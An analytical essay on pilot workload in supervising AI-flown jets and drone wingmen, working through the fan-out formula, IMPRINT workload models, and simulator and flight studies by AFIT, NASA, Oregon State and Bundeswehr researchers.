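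Javorsek made a similar point with a figure for self-driving cars, which would need to drive 275 million miles to prove that they are at least as trustworthy as human drivers. If a car has no fatal crash in *N* miles, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of fatal crashes is below about 3/*N*. Americans have roughly one road death per 92 million miles, so showing that self-driving cars do no worse takes about three times that distance. In 2022 the Air Force had one aircraft for this kind of testing, and Javorsek wanted whole squadrons.

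Counting disengagements can't measure workload, however many flights there are. At these distances and speeds, the safety pilots probably watched the AI very closely, and a pilot can work hard monitoring a reliable AI without ever having to disengage it. The safety pilots also didn't face the full job of a future fighter pilot, because they were responsible for the safety of the flight, not for managing a wider battle.

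The Air Force has since moved the work to ordinary F-16s, in which a pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch, according to DARPA (2026). Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that flights under AI control began in July 2026, and that the pilots on board monitored the AI and checked that each test met its objectives. Highland, who has measured pilots' attention, is taking over the DARPA programme that will use these F-16s.

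The X-62A has also moved on from dogfights. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes eight flights in April 2026 in which an AI made 27 intercepts of real aircraft using an infrared sensor. An AI that flies intercepts would help the pilot earlier in the fight, but the pilot's supervision of it would be harder to measure, because the pilot follows both the AI's work and the mission task on the same display when the enemy is too far away to see. In a dogfight, the AI's work is outside the window and the mission task is inside the cockpit, so an eye tracker can distinguish them.

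### From the pilot's own jet to a wingman

Researchers who measure pilots' attention to wingmen will have the same difficulty. A pilot who looks at a wingman's symbol may be checking up on it or deciding where to send it next. The eye tracker would record the same glance for both, although checking is extra work created by supervising the wingman and deciding where to send it is part of the pilot's job as battle manager.

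Some of the Iowa results should carry over to wingmen. Pilots will have to divide their attention between the autonomy and the mission in either case, so it could help in both to have a cue that tells them when to look and to know which moments in a fight leave room for another decision. Misplaced trust is also a problem in both cases, but a pilot with four wingmen has to judge four machines, each in a different situation.

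A pilot whose own jet is turned the wrong way by an AI feels it at once, even while reading a screen, but a wrong turn by a wingman 20 miles away appears as a symbol changing direction, which the pilot may not be looking at. The pilot can also correct their own jet by taking the stick, whereas a wingman needs a new order. So even if supervising an AI in their own aircraft took very little of pilots' attention, supervising each wingman might take considerably more.

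On the other hand, a wingman's turns don't throw the pilot about, whereas the pilot of an AI-flown jet has to read, think and give orders during turns the AI has chosen. A pilot who flies by hand knows when the next hard turn is coming and can put off a decision until it is over. The change of role may also be difficult in itself. Greg Search, who has flight-tested CCAs, wrote that the greatest challenge was the moment when a single keystroke changed the job from pilot to something else, rather than dealing with errors at high speed (Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*).

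Pilots also risk their own lives when an AI flies their jet. *The Future Combat Pilot*, from the Royal Australian Air Force, favours a human who is "physically invested in the decisions being made", because distance from the violence creates a moral hazard. Being on board gives pilots a strong reason to watch the AI, and it probably made them check it more in the Iowa flights. A wingman needs less supervision because its loss needn't kill anyone, but this doesn't hold when it is flying close to other people or carrying a weapon that the pilot has just cleared it to fire.

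## Calculating how many wingmen one pilot can attend to

Every wingman takes some of the pilot's attention, which limits how many one pilot can manage. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for that limit. It is a useful starting point for CCAs, partly because it is easy to see where its assumptions don't fit a fighter pilot.

### Fan-out

A robot gradually becomes less useful when nobody attends to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it reaches a tree, then stops. A robot's neglect time (*NT*) is how long it stays useful without attention. Its interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person must attend to it to get it doing useful work again.

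One full cycle lasts *IT + NT*, and the machine needs attention for *IT* of it. So it takes up a share *IT/(IT + NT)* of the person's attention. The number of machines that would use up all of the person's attention is one divided by that share, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out:

fan-out = (*NT + IT*)/*IT* = *NT/IT* + 1

The ratio *NT/IT* is the number of other machines the person can serve while the first one works alone, and the 1 stands for that first machine.

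Suppose a wingman needs 10 seconds of interaction and then works on its own for 50 seconds. It takes up a sixth of the pilot's attention, and fan-out is 50/10 + 1, or six.

Both times are harder to determine than the formula suggests. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so its neglect time rises even though it achieves less. A CCA circling far behind the fight would likewise have a long neglect time while contributing little. Neglect time also depends on the user, because someone who distrusts the robot steps in sooner. Pilots who micromanage their wingmen, as Penney worries some will, would therefore have a lower fan-out than squadron mates with identical aircraft.

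Interaction time is mostly thinking, which nobody can observe directly. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many one person could run, then used the equation to calculate interaction time. If robots stay active for a minute at a time and one person can keep six going, each interaction must take about ten seconds.

Real teams tend to fall short of the calculated number. Extra robots are no use if there are only two targets, and they get in each other's way if they all start in the same corner. The person also has to remember what each robot is doing. Returning to any one robot takes more effort as the number of robots grows, so a fan-out calculated from one robot will be too high for eight.

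### A pilot with 40 per cent to spare

Fan-out is calculated for an operator who has no other tasks. In the invented ten-minute fight, a pilot flying alone needed 360 of the 600 seconds for the fighter and the enemy, leaving 40 per cent free. If each wingman takes up a sixth of the pilot's attention, the free time is enough for 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 wingmen, which means two in practice. A third wingman would still help, but all three would then spend part of each cycle waiting for orders.

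A larger share of the pilot's time is free if the wingmen take over some of the pilot's work. If they do searches that would have taken the pilot 80 seconds, the pilot has 320 seconds free instead of 240, which is enough to attend to three wingmen.

By the same arithmetic, a pilot with 40 per cent of their time free would need a fan-out of 20 to use the eight wingmen that Lockheed's chief executive mentioned. With 10 seconds of interaction, each wingman would have to work usefully for 190 seconds between orders. That is over three minutes, while an enemy who appears at 80 miles arrives in four minutes. Such a long interval may be realistic on patrol, but it's hard to believe once missiles have been fired.

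Even two wingmen may be too many. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A pilot who is already busy 60 per cent of the time would exceed that limit with just one wingman, which would raise the figure to 77 per cent. The limit is at best a rough guide, because the studies were not of fighter pilots, who may tolerate being busier for a few minutes.

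These figures are averages, and they assume that the wingmen need help at different times. In a fight they often need it at the same time, because a single enemy turn can upset every wingman's plan. If four wingmen need new orders at once, the pilot has 40 seconds of work to do but can spare only 40 per cent of their attention, so the work takes 100 seconds. The pilot finishes with the first wingman after 25 seconds and starts on the fourth after 75. By then the first has used up its 50 seconds of neglect time and needs help again. In those 100 seconds the two sides may have closed by 33 miles.

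Either halving interaction time to 5 seconds or doubling neglect time to 100 seconds raises fan-out from six to 11. But only the shorter interaction time helps when all the wingmen need attention at once, cutting the time to deal with them all from 100 seconds to 50. A wingman that can operate unattended for twice as long still takes just as long to redirect when the enemy does something unexpected.

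### When the wingman has to wait

Mary Cummings, then at MIT, and Paul Mitchell added waiting to the formula. They distinguish three reasons why a machine in trouble may have to wait. The operator may be thinking about what to tell it, may be busy with another machine, or may not have noticed that it needs help. They count the thinking as part of interaction time. The other two make up the waiting time, *WT*:

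fan-out = *NT*/(*IT + WT*) + 1

If the wingman in the example waits an average of 15 seconds each time, fan-out drops from six to three (50/25 + 1). A pilot with 40 per cent free could then keep only one wingman fully useful.

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters in a simulation where one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator watched their progress, changed the plan when threats or targets appeared and, in some versions, armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. In the most automated version, where people mainly dealt with exceptions, the cut was still 36 per cent. These cuts would reduce the illustrative six wingmen to about two and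 just under four, respectively.

The second result suggests that better autonomy alone won't solve the problem. Automation shortened the queue because there was less to do, but it couldn't make the operator notice a drone in difficulty. The earlier monitoring experiments found the same complacency and loss of awareness, but here the effect is measured in the number of aircraft an operator can handle.

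Fan-out is a poor measure of workload because it falls when a pilot takes longer to notice a wingman's trouble, even though the delay adds no work.

Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, not as a prediction. They also assumed that the drones were identical and their tasks independent. But if a pilot has one CCA jamming a radar so that another can attack it, a delay in helping the first also puts the second at risk.

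### Adding up the load of simultaneous tasks

The fan-out formula is based on a person doing one thing at a time, but pilots constantly overlap tasks, such as listening to the radio while turning. The task models described earlier are meant to represent this overlap.

Many of these calculations use VACP scores, which rate each task on four kinds of demand: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (moving the hands to work the controls). IMPRINT, a simulation program that military researchers often use for this, runs through the mission with varying task times and adds up the scores of all the tasks the person is doing at each moment.

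In an Air Force model described below, for example, navigating the fighter to a target scores 11.2 and watching a drone carry out an attack order scores 10.8, so a pilot doing both has a load of 22. A radio message, which scores 6.6, raises the load to 28.6 until the message ends.

Several IMPRINT studies compare totals like this with a limit of 60. One source for that limit is *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a master's thesis on Predator drones, which pilots fly from a ground station. McGrogan and Schneider modelled 12 hours of the hardest kind of surveillance, such as following a vehicle, with one aircraft. The load was below 58.3 for 90 per cent of the time. They rounded this up to 60 and treated anything higher as overload. An earlier Army model of people at workstations had also used 60.

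Ten experienced Predator pilots said that such missions saturated them and forced them to pass work to the rest of the crew, which gave some reason to think the line was about right. But no experiment showed that pilots start making mistakes at 60. The line marks the busiest tenth of a job that Predator pilots found very hard but still did. It is also based on people who work at desks and can hand tasks to a colleague beside them, which the pilot of an F-22 can't do.

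McGrogan and Schneider's totals also include a penalty for tasks that interfere with each other, following Wickens's idea of separate mental resources. A spoken message worth 4 points, arriving during a course change worth 12, produced a total of 23.3, including 7.3 for the conflict. Three text messages arriving while the pilot followed a target produced a total of 105.8, about two-thirds of it from conflict.

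These penalties make the load climb steeply as aircraft are added. With one or two Predators on quiet missions, the pilot's load almost never exceeded 60. With four, it exceeded 60 for 21 per cent of the time. Adding one demanding event to a quiet shift pushed the load above 60 for 2.6 per cent of the time with one aircraft and 5.9 per cent with two. With four aircraft, the load regularly passed 100, and McGrogan and Schneider considered it unmanageable.

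### Nine pilots, three drones and four enemies

*Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020), from the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), is the closest thing to a workload calculation for CCAs. Its IMPRINT model is based on video from an earlier simulator experiment, Autonomy for Air Combat Missions (ATACM). Nine experienced former military pilots had each flown four fights in a virtual cockpit, commanding three drones by voice against four enemy fighters. In each fight, they had ten minutes to destroy all four fighters before a friendly B-52 bomber arrived and was exposed to any that were left.

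The researchers timed the pilots' tasks from the video and worked out how often each choice or attack succeeded. Their model runs several streams of work in parallel: flying the fighter, fighting with it, using the drones and listening to the radio. They ran it 1,000 times with the drones and 1,000 times with the fighter alone.

| | With three drones | Fighter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 42.3 | 33.8 |
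| Peak load in a typical run | 61 | 47 |
| Enemies surviving, out of four | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Runs in which all four enemies died | 18.4% | 0% |

Commanding the drones raised the average load by a quarter compared with flying alone, which is a moderate burden. But the formation also destroyed 2.42 enemies on average, 11 times the lone fighter's 0.22, a very large gain by the per-target standard described earlier.

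In the run that Andrews and colleagues describe in detail, the load passed 60 twice, both times just after a radio message came in. At the peak of 61, the pilot was scanning the surroundings, checking whether a target was dead and navigating when the call came in. The researchers concluded that pilots could manage the drones most of the time but would need relief from radio calls, which would probably be more frequent in a real operation.

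The conclusion about radio is plausible, and it matches what McGrogan and Schneider found for Predators. The number of overloads is less certain and could be higher or lower. The load was only one point over a limit that had been rounded up from 58.3, and with a limit of 62 neither case would have counted as an overload. But the AFIT model appears to add plain scores without the conflict penalties that were in the totals behind the limit. Including those penalties would have raised the scores, especially when a pilot who gives orders by voice has to listen to somebody else.

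The estimated load is too low because the model omits instrument checks, the physical strain of hard turns and unexpected events. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that including the checks and the strain would probably have raised it. They checked the model's results and timings against the ATACM experiment, but not its workload estimates. The pilots had all filled in NASA-TLX questionnaires under the same condition, so there was no variation for the model to reproduce.

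A more serious problem is that the fighter with three drones was compared with a lone fighter against four enemies, a fight no sensible commander would plan. A fair comparison would be with four piloted fighters, whose leader also has three wingmen to command. That leader's load might be higher or lower than 42.3. Four piloted fighters would surely also destroy more than 0.22 enemies, so some of the drones' apparent advantage comes simply from having four aircraft.

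The design also gave the drones little chance to relieve the pilot, who had the same jobs in both versions apart from using the drones. In terms of the earlier algebra, Andrews and colleagues in effect set *r*, the work that wingmen take off the pilot, close to zero and then calculated *nc*, the work that the wingmen add. As expected under those conditions, the total went up.

### From "turn left" to "attack target 1"

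How much work an order takes depends partly on how abstract it is, which is called its command level. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), the thesis behind the AFIT paper, compares three levels using the same model. At the lowest level, the pilot steers the drone. At the middle level, the pilot orders the drone to intercept a target or join a formation, and the drone works out the route. At the highest level, the pilot orders it to attack, and the drone also chooses the tactics, though the pilot can veto them.

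A pilot needs many steering orders to achieve what one attack order does, so Andrews gave the levels very different times.

| What the pilot does | Time to give the orders | Average load | Enemies surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers drones ("turn left 45 degrees") | 40 s | 43.2 | 2.47 |
| Directs drones ("intercept target 1") | 10 s | 42.7 | 1.78 |
| Assigns targets ("attack target 1") | 5 s | 42.2 | 1.42 |
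| Mixes all three and stays out of the fight | varies | 19.8 | 1.95 |
| Fights alone, without drones | none | 33.8 | 3.78 |

Moving from steering to attack orders cut the time by seven-eighths but the average load by only 2 per cent. The load barely fell because giving an order and watching the drone carry it out each scored about 11 at every level, and a pilot who finished sooner went on to another task with a similar score. Pilots used the time saved to destroy enemies, and the formation killed about two-thirds more of them with attack orders than with steering.

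Fan-out depends heavily on the level of command. If a wingman stays useful for 50 seconds after any order, fan-out is about two with steering, six with directed interceptions and 11 with attack orders. Average load measures something different, and a designer who looked only at it would conclude that command level hardly matters.

In the table, the drones relieved the pilot only when the pilot stayed out of the fight. The average load was then 19.8, less than half of what it was when the pilot fought alongside the drones and well below that of the pilot flying alone. The formation destroyed slightly fewer enemies, 2.05 instead of 2.42. This is the battle manager role that advocates describe, and in the model it works because the pilot no longer fights.

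Andrews assumed that the pilot could command from a distance, but an air force may not be able to arrange that. Enemy fighters may force the pilot into the fight, and an air force that has paid for an F-22 full of missiles will be reluctant to hold it back, as the law of stretched systems would predict.

Attack orders alone destroyed the most enemies, but Andrews recommended mixing the levels because pilots must be able to anticipate what a drone will do, which is harder if they only ever name the target. The advantage of attack orders also depends on software that fights nearly as well as a pilot. If it doesn't, a pilot who spends five seconds giving an order may then spend a minute correcting the drone.

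Abstract orders can take a long time to give. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that has a long neglect time, meaning it can work alone for a long time, but takes its instructions as statements in formal logic. Writing those instructions would take so long that the user would be worse off. A pilot who has to spell out the conditions under which a CCA may attack, retreat or ask for help could have a milder version of the same problem.

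### Seventy-six drones and no extra work

Workload doesn't necessarily rise with the number of aircraft. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots who supervise drones for the delivery company Wing. In a simulation of the Dallas area, each pilot worked one hour with about 30 drones in the air and another with an average of 76. Crewed aircraft sometimes flew near the drones, and bad weather arrived towards the end of the hour.

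The researchers at Oregon State University recorded heartbeat, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, and used an algorithm to estimate workload from these measurements on a scale of 0 to 100. The estimate was about 29 with either number of drones, far below the overload threshold of 60. The pilots also rated their workload as low.

IMPRINT had predicted overall workloads of 78 and 92, well into overload and about three times what the sensors recorded, even though Adams and colleagues had changed the model so that monitoring load grew more slowly. The usual method adds the same load for each extra aircraft, so going from 30 to 76 would multiply the monitoring load by two and a half. Adams and colleagues thought this was wrong for highly autonomous drones, because people scan a crowded display efficiently. They used a logarithmic formula instead, in which the monitoring load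 for *n* drones is *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*), where *a* is the load for one. This rises by only 17 per cent between 30 and 76.

The two scales may not match exactly, but an error that large is reason to be cautious about every IMPRINT figure that nobody has checked against data from people, including AFIT's 42.3 and 33.8. The comparison between those two figures is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

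Adams and colleagues wrote that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse, but six pilots are too few to support that claim. All six also did the busier hour second, after they had learned what to expect, and several had said the uncertainty made the first session harder. Practice could have hidden a small increase in workload. The pilots were supposed to pause deliveries when the weather turned bad, but a few still hadn't done so several minutes later, probably because they hadn't seen the new report. This delay is an example of what Cummings and Mitchell call waiting time, and it occurred even though the pilots were far from overloaded.

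NASA researchers found a clear drawback with far fewer aircraft. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty drone pilots each fly one, three and five simulated aircraft the size of an MQ-9 Reaper. In each 40-minute session, the pilots sent the aircraft to circle over a series of sites for four or five minutes at a time. They also had to avoid other traffic, with the help of alerts and suggested manoeuvres.

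| | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Missions per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Time wasted circling after a mission was over | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

Safety held up well as aircraft were added, but efficiency fell. With five aircraft, each one circled for an average of three and a half minutes after finishing because the pilot hadn't yet sent it on. The pilots reported more workload with each increase and said that three was about the most they could comfortably manage. The mission counts are consistent with that limit, since going from one aircraft to three added more than three missions per extra aircraft, while going from three to five added fewer than two.

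The pilots did well when an alert prompted them to act, but badly when they had to remember to act. No alert sounded when an aircraft had finished circling or when it was safe to return to course, so better alerts would prevent some of the waste. The pilots also wanted to program routes and circling times in advance. Alerts were less effective when two came at once. The pilots responded to the aircraft they were already looking at after about 17 seconds and to the other after nearly 30, and some didn't realise there was a second problem until its alert became more urgent.

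The two experiments differed mainly in what each extra aircraft needed from the pilot. A Wing drone plans and flies its own delivery. The pilot mostly watches for crewed aircraft and weather, and can pause deliveries for the whole fleet with one command. So another drone adds almost no interaction time, and fan-out becomes very large. Each of NASA's aircraft needed its own route, timer, checklist and calls to air traffic control.

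Oregon State University's later *Drones for disaster response* (2025) supports this explanation, since pilots had more trouble with four aircraft that needed individual orders than with 76 that didn't. Certified pilots each supervised four large firefighting drones in a simulated wildfire. They took spoken orders from a coordinator, passed them to individual aircraft and replied by radio. They could manage four drones even in complex situations, but they performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two intruders appeared at the same time in distant places.

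CCAs could resemble either kind of aircraft, depending on the phase of the mission. On patrol, a good one might need as little attention as a delivery drone. In the missile phase, each may have a different target, and Air Force policy requires a human decision for every weapon release, so autonomy cannot reduce interaction time to zero. Those decisions are also likely to come close together. If a fighter pilot took 30 seconds to reach the second of two urgent requests, as NASA's pilots did, the enemy could be ten miles closer by then.

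The pilots in the NASA and Oregon State studies also had only the drones to fly, so none of these results shows how much attention a fighter pilot has left for wingmen while flying the fighter. The 40 per cent used in the calculations above was invented, and better estimates have to come from experiments that compare pilots' flying with and without drone tasks.

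## Fighter pilots commanding wingmen in simulators and in flight

Researchers can gauge how much attention drones take from a pilot by measuring how much worse the pilot flies while commanding them. In *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013), two officers then studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, measured this in 34 F/A-18 aviators at a naval air station in California. They used the Navy's training simulators, which surround a realistic cockpit with screens but don't move.

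### Close formation with a tablet on the canopy rail

Each pilot had to stay beside a computer-flown leader for five minutes at a time, about 80 feet away, measured cockpit to cockpit. In every session the leader flew the same path, with three turns, to intercept two MiG-29s. The leader dealt with the enemy fighters, so the pilot only had to hold position and do whatever extra task the researchers had set.

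After a warm-up, the pilots flew with no extra task. They then flew two more sessions in random order, one with a familiar task and one with drones.

For the familiar task, which F/A-18 pilots practise often, the pilots took down a tank's coordinates from the radio, entered them in the aircraft's computer, read them back and found the tank with the infrared camera in their targeting pod. The task took about 47 actions.

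For the drone task, a tablet on the left canopy rail showed four places where an anti-aircraft missile battery might be. The pilot sent two reconnaissance drones to photograph them by touching each drone and dragging a line to its destination. The pilot then zoomed in on the pictures to look for launchers and sent attack drones. The software always had the battery shoot down the first two, so the pilot had to send more, check a new picture and declare the site safe. The task took at least 36 actions.

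| | No extra task | Targeting pod | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the leader | 166 ft | 238 ft | 281 ft |
| Average variation during a session (standard deviation) | 75 ft | 100 ft | 129 ft |
| Pilots who finished the extra task | – | 71% | 76% |

The pilots flew worse when they had an extra task. Of the 33 pilots whose distance from the leader McMullen and Grass analysed, 31 flew further away with the drones than with no extra task.

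The evidence that drones were worse than the pod is weaker. Pilots averaged 43 feet farther from the leader with the drones than with the pod, a statistically significant difference, but 12 of the 33 flew closer with the drones. Three others account for much of the difference, because each averaged more than 650 feet from the leader while commanding the drones. Without those three, the difference falls to 14 feet, with averages of 221 feet with the pod and 235 with the drones.

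Those three pilots still matter, though, because someone who drifts 800 feet from a leader has more or less stopped flying formation. An occasional failure like that may be more dangerous than a small decline in every pilot's performance.

The result also depended on the simulator. The 25 pilots who used the Super Hornet simulators averaged 233 feet with the pod and 257 with the drones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Only the eight who used the simulator for the older Hornet showed a significant difference, averaging 253 feet with the pod and 355 with the drones.

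The measurements were also noisy. McMullen and Grass couldn't export data from the simulators, so they replayed each session and copied down the distance every six seconds. In the Super Hornet replays the aircraft seemed to jump about, so the researchers smoothed out the jumps using a cut-off chosen separately for each session. The unsmoothed figures gave broadly the same result, but a gap of a few dozen feet is small compared with these corrections.

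Even a firm difference wouldn't prove that drones are inherently more distracting than a pod. The pilots had years of practice with the pod but only one short training scenario with the tablet, and they had to look to the side of the cockpit to use the tablet. The number of actions can't explain the difference, since the drone task required fewer actions than the pod task.

Everyone flew without an extra task first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the later sessions. Practice seems the more likely influence over a few five-minute flights, and it would have helped the pilots hold position in the later sessions. If so, the extra tasks impaired their ability to hold position somewhat more than the table shows.

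The close formation was artificial. McMullen and Grass chose it because a lapse of attention shows up quickly when the leader is 80 feet away. A pilot with miles of empty sky around could look down for ten seconds without harm. A pilot commanding CCAs is also more likely to lead a formation than to follow in one.

### Similar ratings, different flying

After the last session, the pilots rated their workload in all three on a scale that ran from boredom, through an ideal level, to "helmet fire". Nearly all rated formation flying by itself as boring or low. The ratings for the pod and the drones were almost the same. For each, about 45 per cent of the pilots chose somewhere between low and ideal, and the rest chose between ideal and challenging.

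If the drones did disturb the flying more, the workload ratings did not show it. The pilots may have held formation less accurately instead of working harder, which would have kept their workload tolerable. They also gave all three ratings from memory at the end, which could have obscured a small difference. McMullen and Grass fitted the pilots with chest straps to record heart and breathing rates, but the recordings were too patchy to use.

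More experienced pilots did not do detectably better when given an extra task. The pilots had between 400 and 3,200 flying hours, and across that range the average distance from the leader in sessions with an extra task fell by only about 35 feet, far less than the differences between individual pilots. But the researchers had deliberately recruited pilots of middling qualification, and all of them were new to the tablet. Spending 500 hours commanding drones might help a pilot much more than another 500 hours of flying.

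Flying also seems to have slowed the drone task. Someone working at a reasonable speed with nothing else to do could clear the battery in about 145 seconds, but the pilots who cleared it took an average of 230. About half the pilots sent attack drones in pairs, which saved time but risked losing both. Five pilots looked at a picture of destroyed launchers and marked the site as still dangerous. One pilot, who had lost two drones by the end of his session, told the researchers he was confused about what his commander would want after such losses, a problem that improving the tablet would not have solved.

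The experiment measured how much work the drones added for the pilot, but gave them no chance to save the pilot any. The session without an extra task had no missile battery, so the pilots got the drones and a new job together. A better test of relief would have had the pilots attack the same battery twice, once with their own sensors and weapons and once with the drones.

The interface is also more than a decade old. Its drones could fly themselves to a destination but couldn't recognize a launcher or choose a tactic, so the pilot had to do both. CCAs should need fewer orders. On the other hand, the pilots worked with the six drones for only five minutes and had no enemy to fight themselves.

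### Four wingmen, mixed or identical

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has run longer missions in a more modern simulator. In an experiment it reported in 2025, seven pilots of fourth- and fifth-generation fighters each flew two missions of 60 to 90 minutes while supervising four CCAs. They had to choose the most suitable CCA to attack each of a series of ground targets, then leave before an enemy interceptor arrived.

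The researchers tested whether a mixed team is harder to manage than a uniform one. In one mission, the four CCAs had limited fuel, different names, such as Viper and Cobra, and different weapons, so that one might carry only bombs and another only guns and missiles. In the other mission, all four had the same name, full tanks and every kind of weapon. The mixed team would presumably take more effort, since the pilot has to remember which aircraft can do what.

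The pilots' NASA-TLX ratings showed no such difference. Since few fighter pilots are available for research, the laboratory used a Bayesian method, which starts from an estimate based on earlier data and revises it with new data. The earlier data came from 13 pilots in an experiment on trust. PsyPost reported that pilots in that experiment also supervised four CCAs. On a seven-point scale, the estimated difference between the mixed and uniform teams was 0.07 points, with a 95 per cent chance that the true value lay between −0.09 and 0.21.

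Those narrow limits suggest that any difference is small, but much of the precision presumably comes from the 13 earlier pilots. A data-entry error also gave the seven new pilots a five-point scale, so the researchers had to convert their answers. The researchers pointed out that identical CCAs use up fuel and weapons at different rates, so by the middle of a mission both teams may have been mixed.

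If that last explanation is right, buying identical wingmen won't spare the pilot from having to track what each has left, because the wingmen stop being identical as soon as they begin to fight.

The result doesn't show whether four CCAs relieve a pilot, because nobody flew the missions without them. Both teams could have made the job much harder or much easier by the same amount. The analysis also covered only the first seven of a planned 16 pilots, and it left out the brain activity that the laboratory had recorded. Those recordings might show brief peaks in workload that one rating per mission can't.

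### German pilots with drones and swarms

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich have studied the same problem for the Future Combat Air System, a European programme meant to combine crewed fighters with drones. Their simulator has a generic fighter cockpit with three touchscreens inside a projection dome. Eight serving German Air Force pilots each trained on it for two days and then flew six missions from take-off to landing.

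The pilots commanded two kinds of aircraft. The more capable kind resembled a CCA. The pilot gave it a task, and it planned its own route and managed its own sensors and weapons. The other kind was a cheap drone that flew in a self-organizing swarm of about ten, and the pilot commanded the swarm as a single wingman.

Each pilot flew three missions of increasing difficulty, and flew each mission with two different teams. The scores are NASA-TLX averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

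| Mission | Team | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Find a few mobile targets among known defences | Several capable drones | 34.3 |
| | One capable drone and a swarm | 29.5 |
| Find an urgent target in partly known territory | Several capable drones | 36.5 |
| | The same drones and a swarm | 36.5 |
| Suppress air defences so that other aircraft can get through | Several capable drones, free to pick targets within an area | 41.8 |
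| | The same number of drones and a swarm of decoys | 49.0 |

In the second mission, the swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft under the pilot's command without changing the average workload rating. It could also search the target area in 45 seconds, compared with 225 for a single capable drone. This is good support for the idea that workload depends on how many things need separate orders, not on how many are flying. The delivery-drone pilots who supervised 76 aircraft as easily as 30 are a similar case.

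The swarm seems to have helped in the first mission for a different reason. The researchers assumed that enemy radar couldn't detect such small drones. It could detect the larger ones, and when they came within range the enemy sent up interceptors. The team was exposed to searching radars for an average of 783 seconds when the larger drones did the search, compared with 162 seconds when the swarm did. So the pilots probably had less to do because they faced less opposition. Task models like those used at AFIT wouldn't show this relief unless the analyst let the enemy react to the wingmen.

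The third mission is harder to interpret because the team with the lower workload differed in two ways. It had no decoys, and its drones were allowed to choose and attack missile sites by themselves within an area the pilot marked out. The seven-point difference could come from either change or both.

The effect on the pilots' awareness was more worrying. After flying with the drones that chose their own targets, three-quarters of the pilots couldn't say how many missile systems they had encountered or what types they were. The researchers saw this as a drawback of more autonomy, and it looks much like the loss of awareness that Endsley and Kiris found in people who had handed over their decisions. Recalling details after landing is a stricter test than knowing them at the time, and a pilot may not need to remember a missile site that a drone has already destroyed. But a pilot who has to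 take over mid-mission would need this information.

The researchers also estimated what the pilots were doing from moment to moment, partly by tracking where they looked. During the first mission with the capable drones, pilots spent about 46 per cent of the time flying and navigating, 53 per cent checking the tactical situation, 32 per cent monitoring the drones and 27 per cent planning. The total exceeds 100 per cent because pilots often did several things at once. They could use an autopilot, which must have left them freer than pilots flying by hand in a fight.

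According to the researchers, the pilots trusted the drones enough to keep monitoring to a minimum. Monitoring still took up nearly a third of the mission, and it would probably take longer with drones that pilots trusted less.

The pilots were enthusiastic overall, and more than half could imagine using such a system in real operations. They accomplished the main aim of every mission, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. But one pilot missed a secondary task, another strayed from the aircraft he was meant to protect, and pilots twice came closer to enemy interceptors than the rules allowed. Every team included drones, as in the American experiment, so it is impossible to say whether the same pilots would have made fewer mistakes without them.

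Researchers at the same university later studied how pilots give orders. They built four methods into the simulator: tapping the touchscreen, drawing gestures on it, speaking, and looking at something while pressing a button. They tested the methods and the wider system in four studies with German fighter pilots and concluded that the design was suitable for guiding several drones. Giving orders faster shortens interaction time but doesn't reduce the 53 per cent of the mission that the pilots spent working out what was going on.

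### What the flights have demonstrated

Flight tests have mostly addressed the more basic question of whether a drone can receive and carry out orders from a fighter. Drones can clearly do this now.

In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges describes a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air combat scenario. Unlike the F-16C, the F-15E has a second seat for a weapon systems officer. Even rough workload ratings from the two cockpits might therefore give some idea of how much of the extra work a second person can absorb.

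On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, a combat drone made by General Atomics, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The tablet worked through a new computer module that makes it easier to add software to the F-22, as TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains. Lockheed Martin (2025), the F-22's manufacturer, praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces" that let the pilot of a single-seat aircraft command a drone. But even a simple tablet can take the pilot's eyes away from everything else, as Penney warned.

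The two aircraft types flew together again from Edwards Air Force Base in California in early 2026. Army Recognition lists several kinds of orders, including flying to waypoints, patrolling an area and engaging an airborne threat. These probably require quite different amounts of attention. Flights like this one could be used to check the simulator times that Andrews used for different kinds of orders.

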